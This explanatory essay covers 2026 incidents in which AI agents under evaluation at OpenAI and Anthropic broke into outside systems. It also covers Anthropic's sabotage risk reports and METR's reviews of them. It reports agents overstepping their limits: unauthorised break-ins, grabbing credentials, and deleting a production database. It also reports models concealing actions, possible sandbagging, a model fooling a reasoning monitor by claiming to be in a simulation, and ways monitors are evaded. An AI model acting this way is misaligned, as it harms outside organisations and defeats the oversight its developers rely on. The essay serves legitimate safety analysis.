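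The defence applies least well to the Medicare break-in. The agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, but it was assigned to research medical spending and hadn't been told to attack anything.

### Supervision at the firms best placed to provide it

These explanations are more persuasive about the risk to customers than about the limited-autonomy argument. In these cases, nobody reviewed the agents' actions in time to prevent the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic could see the models' reasoning, control the machines they ran on and call on security staff at any hour. A car-rental software company has none of these advantages. If the laboratories do not closely supervise their agents, there seems little reason to assume that other companies do.

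Most of these incidents show what happens when supervision is absent, and they leave open how well serious supervision would work. The laboratories hadn't assigned people to watch each agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations alone and relied on the sandbox to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

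The reply is a better defence of the laboratories than of the limited-autonomy argument, whose premise is that supervision is already in place. It also doesn't cover the cases in which people did look, such as the 27 June decision at OpenAI. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. It suspects that such flaws contributed to its incidents.

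The damage was far from catastrophic, and Hugging Face's defences ended the worst attack. Nevertheless, one of the METR investigation's three authors, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The concern is that these agents were skilled enough to break into a well-defended company while the people responsible for them didn't know it was happening.

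### Pauses and new alarms

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It had reported that every workload in that model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still receiving a little traffic.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed human review. The company says the incidents changed its view of how much harm known kinds of misalignment can do, which is also relevant to its risk ratings.

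Both companies have moved towards monitoring agents while they work. OpenAI is extending automated checks of its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule might have reversed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach, and the run continued.

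When an agent appears to be escaping its test environment, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action, ends the task, and then alerts a person. As in auto mode, software makes the immediate decision. In Anthropic's tests, live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. This is a good reason to withhold the agent's prose from the classifier, as auto mode does.

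There is some evidence that live monitoring shortens the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the alarm allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days, but an agent had again got into a government database before anyone stopped it.

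### Outside investigators and mandatory reporting

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from this investigation.

In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same level of access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The researchers can still find things a company has missed or would prefer not to publish, but there are too many agent actions for them to review as they happen. Even Anthropic had to use Claude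 in its own search to read the 9.2 million transcripts its first scan had flagged.

In November, Australia's government accepted the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare break-in. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator will be able to evaluate models and impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to legislate these rules in 2027. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

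A company can't report a break-in it hasn't discovered, so a duty to report would address only the second part of the 84-day delay, between discovery and notification. OpenAI did not discover the Medicare break-in for the first 54 days.

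## Anthropic's risk reports and the place of supervision in them

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of long reports on why it thinks its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The reports give in full an argument that people usually shorten to a remark about supervision. Even in the first report, human supervision was only part of the case. By August 2026, the case depended mostly on the claim that the models can't hide what they are doing.

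### A model that failed on long tasks

Anthropic published the first report, a pilot, on 28 October 2025. Bowman and colleagues described it as practice for reports the company might later have to write under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report covers "sabotage risk", the risk that misaligned actions a model takes on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly spoil a safety experiment, which would hurt nobody that day but might lead the company to trust a more dangerous successor.

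For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, because it didn't think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on one. The rating rested heavily on three claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
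3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims are about capability and would hold even if nobody was watching. Opus 4 still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had invented. A model like that would struggle to carry out a secret plan with many steps.

For the second claim, Anthropic used tests such as SHADE-Arena, in which a model gets an ordinary job and a harmful side job and must finish both without a monitor noticing. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side job. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have improved the results.

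Anthropic treated human supervision as part of monitoring. It listed staff who notice odd behaviour during their own work, automated checks of Claude Code records after the event, checks on pull requests, and ordinary security monitoring. It called its monitoring and security "incomplete but nontrivial" and named them as one of four factors supporting its risk rating. The others were the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals and its similarity to earlier models. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of the four could raise the risk substantially.

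Anthropic also said it had strong evidence against harm that requires long, reliable and undetected work, and weaker evidence against harm from a single action. Having a person approve each command helps most against single actions, so the supervision premise would have helped most where the rest of the case was weakest. But few single actions come close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking the company's secrets, which it considered the route furthest from catastrophic harm.

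### METR's agreement and its doubts

Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and answered its questions in writing and in interviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the rating. METR raised nine minor issues and three significant ones but thought none serious enough to change the conclusion.

One minor issue concerned the "tens of minutes" figure. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as running the model 1,000 times and taking a vote. It didn't think this made the model dangerous, because the setup would be impractical and sabotage would require far more than hour-long tasks. Still, the example shows that a model's apparent limits depend partly on what people have tried with it.

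METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a dangerous aim would have to think about it in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. METR replied that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in the text. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and lowered its confidence only slightly. The doubt matters more for later models, because Anthropic's case came to depend more on reading what they write.

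### Opus 4.6, with and without human operators

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes two extremes. If models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed everything they did, serious sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, much as senior employees do, serious sabotage would be "highly plausible". How plausible would depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

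The first situation roughly combines the limited-autonomy and capability arguments, and Anthropic didn't claim to be in it. It said its staff used Opus 4.6 heavily for research, training and security work, "in settings both with and without human operators". It described the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Four months earlier, in its report on Opus 4, the company had put the limit at tasks that would take tens of minutes.

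The rating nevertheless stayed at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now relied on four claims. The first three were that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests had found no sign of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The fourth was that limits on the model's unwritten reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards were in place.

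Some of the evidence for the first claim comes from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave. The misbehavior was usually obvious, and models trained to lie about certain subjects tended to admit it when pressed. This suggests a subtly scheming model is hard to produce by accident, although the researchers mostly worked with weaker models than Opus 4.6.

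Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score the company's training exercises from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power. None of the exercises it managed to score got more than 18. This is weaker evidence because one Claude model was judging whether another's training was safe.

Anthropic had also seen Opus 4.6 overstep. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use and on rare unauthorised emails. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to complete its task by any means and thought prompting could correct it. In April, an agent running on Opus 4.6 found a stray token at PocketOS and deleted the company's production database. The February rating didn't cover that kind of harm, because losing a bookings database does not contribute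 to a global catastrophe. But Anthropic had already described the behaviour, and PocketOS's written rules did not prevent it.

The same month, Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) repeated the sabotage argument and also covered three other dangers. It rated the risk from models automating research and development "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

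### Weeks of deployment without a major incident

METR again agreed with Anthropic on sabotage in its March review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). It drew on its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's evidence, and said that weeks of public deployment without a major incident supported its confidence.

That was reasonable evidence in March. Large numbers of people were using Opus 4.6, and someone would probably have noticed if it often tried to sabotage their work. But the inference works only if somebody notices the incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in January. The incident was already a few weeks old when METR wrote its review, but nobody involved knew about it, and Anthropic did not find out until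 August.

METR's remark was still true as written, since the January break-in happened in a cyber evaluation and not in public use. But it is weaker evidence given how long discovery can take. Suppose each serious incident has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered within six weeks (an invented figure). If five had happened, there would still be a 59% chance that none had been discovered by then. A month or two without a known incident is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage, but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden cases.

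Anthropic's own argument has a similar weakness. In February it inferred that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because Opus 4.5, a similar model, had shown no significant warning signs of consistent dangerous goals. It added that such reasoning could not establish the safety of all future models, because it depends on experience with a close predecessor. The summer's incidents did not reveal a model with a secret long-term goal, so the argument still holds in that narrow form. But models did serious harm for the sake of a task in those incidents, so Anthropic can no longer cite a record free of such harm.

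By April Anthropic was describing such behaviour more openly. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions had actively tried to conceal them. Anthropic now placed less weight on how long a task the model could complete than on whether it could complete one in secret. The contents list of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action under capabilities.

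### Three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The section examines eight routes to catastrophe, including copying the model out of the company's computers, hiding weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit, and undermining decisions within a major government.

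The August report organises the argument differently from the earlier ones. Anthropic starts from the total harm it expects from misaligned behaviour after its safeguards have done their work, and divides most of that harm among three kinds of misalignment:

- **Known misalignment** is any kind the company has reason to think its models already have, such as reckless pursuit of a task.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would be severe and would appear across a wide range of situations, but nobody has discovered it.
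- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would also be severe, but it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

The simulations by Lynch and colleagues illustrate the last kind. In certain high-stakes scenarios, agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect later results. Such behaviour counts as known once researchers have found it.

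For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

*expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not mitigated*

Anthropic's argument depends on the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment certainly occurs, so the company argues that the harm is low and that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. A pervasive hidden flaw could be disastrous, so the company argues mainly that one is very unlikely to exist, and claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain one. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably catch the problem, though it is less confident that the expected harm is low than that there is no pervasive flaw.

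### Wider permissions, in invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to maintain the code that trains its next model. The agent can edit one repository, and an engineer approves every change. The figures below are invented and use a scale on which 100 is a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not mitigated | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
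| Known | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.002 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.02 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | | 0.12 |

Now the laboratory stops asking the engineer to approve changes. The model is the same, so the first two columns don't change, but the safeguards catch less. If the unmitigated shares rise to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected harms become 0.15, 0.06 and 0.06, and the total more than doubles to 0.27.

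Next, the laboratory gives the agent credentials for the rest of its systems, which doubles the harm that each kind of misalignment could do. The total doubles to 0.54, four and a half times the original figure, although the model has not changed.

The premises of the limited-autonomy argument therefore belong in the last two factors. Limited access reduces the harm an agent can do, while supervision and recovery reduce how much of it gets through. None of them makes misalignment less likely. However, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a given context. An agent with wider permissions meets new situations, some of which may bring out behaviour that never appeared before, so context-dependent misalignment could also become more likely.

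### Models that cannot keep a secret

Most of the August argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. It points to tests in which the models do badly at working out a plan without writing the steps down, keeping something out of their written reasoning, making a harmful action look innocent, and misbehaving only when they are likely to get away with it.

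This claim comes first because so much of the other evidence is an absence of bad signs. Months of clean tests and monitoring records are very weak evidence if a model can hide those signs. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Suppose the model in the example above turned out to be good at hiding a flaw. Clean test results would then be weaker evidence, so the laboratory would have to raise its estimate that a pervasive flaw exists and also the unmitigated share, say from 0.002 to 0.02 and from 0.5 to 0.9. That row alone would come to 0.9, more than seven times the original total. Multiplying and adding separate factors can make an argument's estimates look independent when several of them depend on the same assumption.

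Tests may not be able to establish that a model is bad at hiding things. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's admission that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can, in order to be deployed with less monitoring. It could also sandbag for a good reason, because a model that dislikes dishonesty might perform badly on a test of deception. In either case, researchers would underestimate its abilities.

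The pilot report contains the company's best answer. To fool these tests, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested and decide to underperform, without reasoning about it in writing. It would also have to avoid giving itself away anywhere else staff and monitors could see it. That would be hard for a model that makes obvious mistakes, though METR's point about "instinctual" reasoning applies here too, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

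Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing its monitoring of AI agents (METR, 2026). Playing the role of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. The test also shows that the monitoring depends heavily on a model writing out its reasoning.

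### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said its claims, taken together, still supported a "very low" rating, but it chose the higher one out of caution because it had become less certain.

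A company that becomes less sure of its reasoning should raise its risk rating even if it can't find a faulty step, because an argument with a reassuring conclusion can still be wrong. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound, but there is a 5% chance that it is broken, in which case the risk is 1 in 100 (these figures are also invented). The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and most of that comes from the possibility of a mistake.

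The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the document claim by claim, agrees with the higher rating for this reason. He also notes a simpler reason, which is that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

Anthropic wrote the report while the incidents were still being discovered. The report's cut-off date was 15 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic had searched its own records. In September, Anthropic had still not assessed the transcripts from the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, one of the two models that the August rating mainly concerns.

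### What critics dispute

As part of the case for its safeguards, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once to do serious damage, that many of its attempts would fall under some kind of monitoring, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice, because it had missed three break-ins by its own models until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

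Those break-ins, however, happened in evaluations that an outside partner had built, and Anthropic has since added live monitoring. The claim about repeated attempts also mostly concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, which it monitors in other ways. But the August report's own disclosures, as Mowshowitz lists them, include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. So Anthropic can't assume that its internal use is always well monitored.

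He is also unconvinced that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to hold in check a pervasive flaw that nobody knows about, because nobody has probably done anything about a flaw they haven't detected. This goes a little too far, since some safeguards work even against undetected flaws. A correctly configured sandbox that blocks internet access stops a model from copying itself out whether or not anyone suspects the model, though Anthropic's four incidents happened because the sandbox was configured incorrectly.

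Another objection is that Anthropic listed eight routes to catastrophe and explained why it had dealt with each, but the next failure may be one it didn't think of. Mowshowitz says the list would be better evidence if, like a held-out test, it included dangers the company had not prepared for. The events at OpenAI fit his point fairly well, since much of what he saw there was incidental harm, including damage to the training process, by agents trying to pass a test. Anthropic's more general claims, that its models lack covert abilities and consistent dangerous goals, would also apply to unlisted routes. They are less reassuring about a model that does harm openly while nobody is looking.

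The misalignment section also leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic's February description of the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The narrower scope is defensible, since errors are easier to catch when the model isn't trying to hide them, and a report can't cover everything. But an agent that deletes the wrong thing because it misjudged what a command would affect might fall outside the August section, even though supervision and limited access are the safeguards against that mistake.

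Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which it treats as harder to find but less likely to do great harm. Mowshowitz points out that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, which would cover most of its real work. Anthropic partly concedes this by listing, among the report's limitations, that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

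### Outside reviews and other developers

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have had outsiders review the whole August report. METR later reviewed two parts of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

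METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November. The review agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

If they had, Anthropic was closer than it thought to the second of its February situations, in which models do senior technical work with very little oversight. By October, critics were quoting Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. People may still supervise the tasks Claude leads, but they make fewer of the decisions, so the company depends more on monitoring and on its evidence about the models' goals.

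Anthropic's August risk report appears to be its latest. In February, the company expected to publish one every three to six months, which would put the next between November 2026 and February 2027.

The nearest equivalent for other developers is a METR study from May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. Monitors caught over 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. About a week after METR published the study, OpenAI staff saw one of the company's agents using the unauthorised message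 board.
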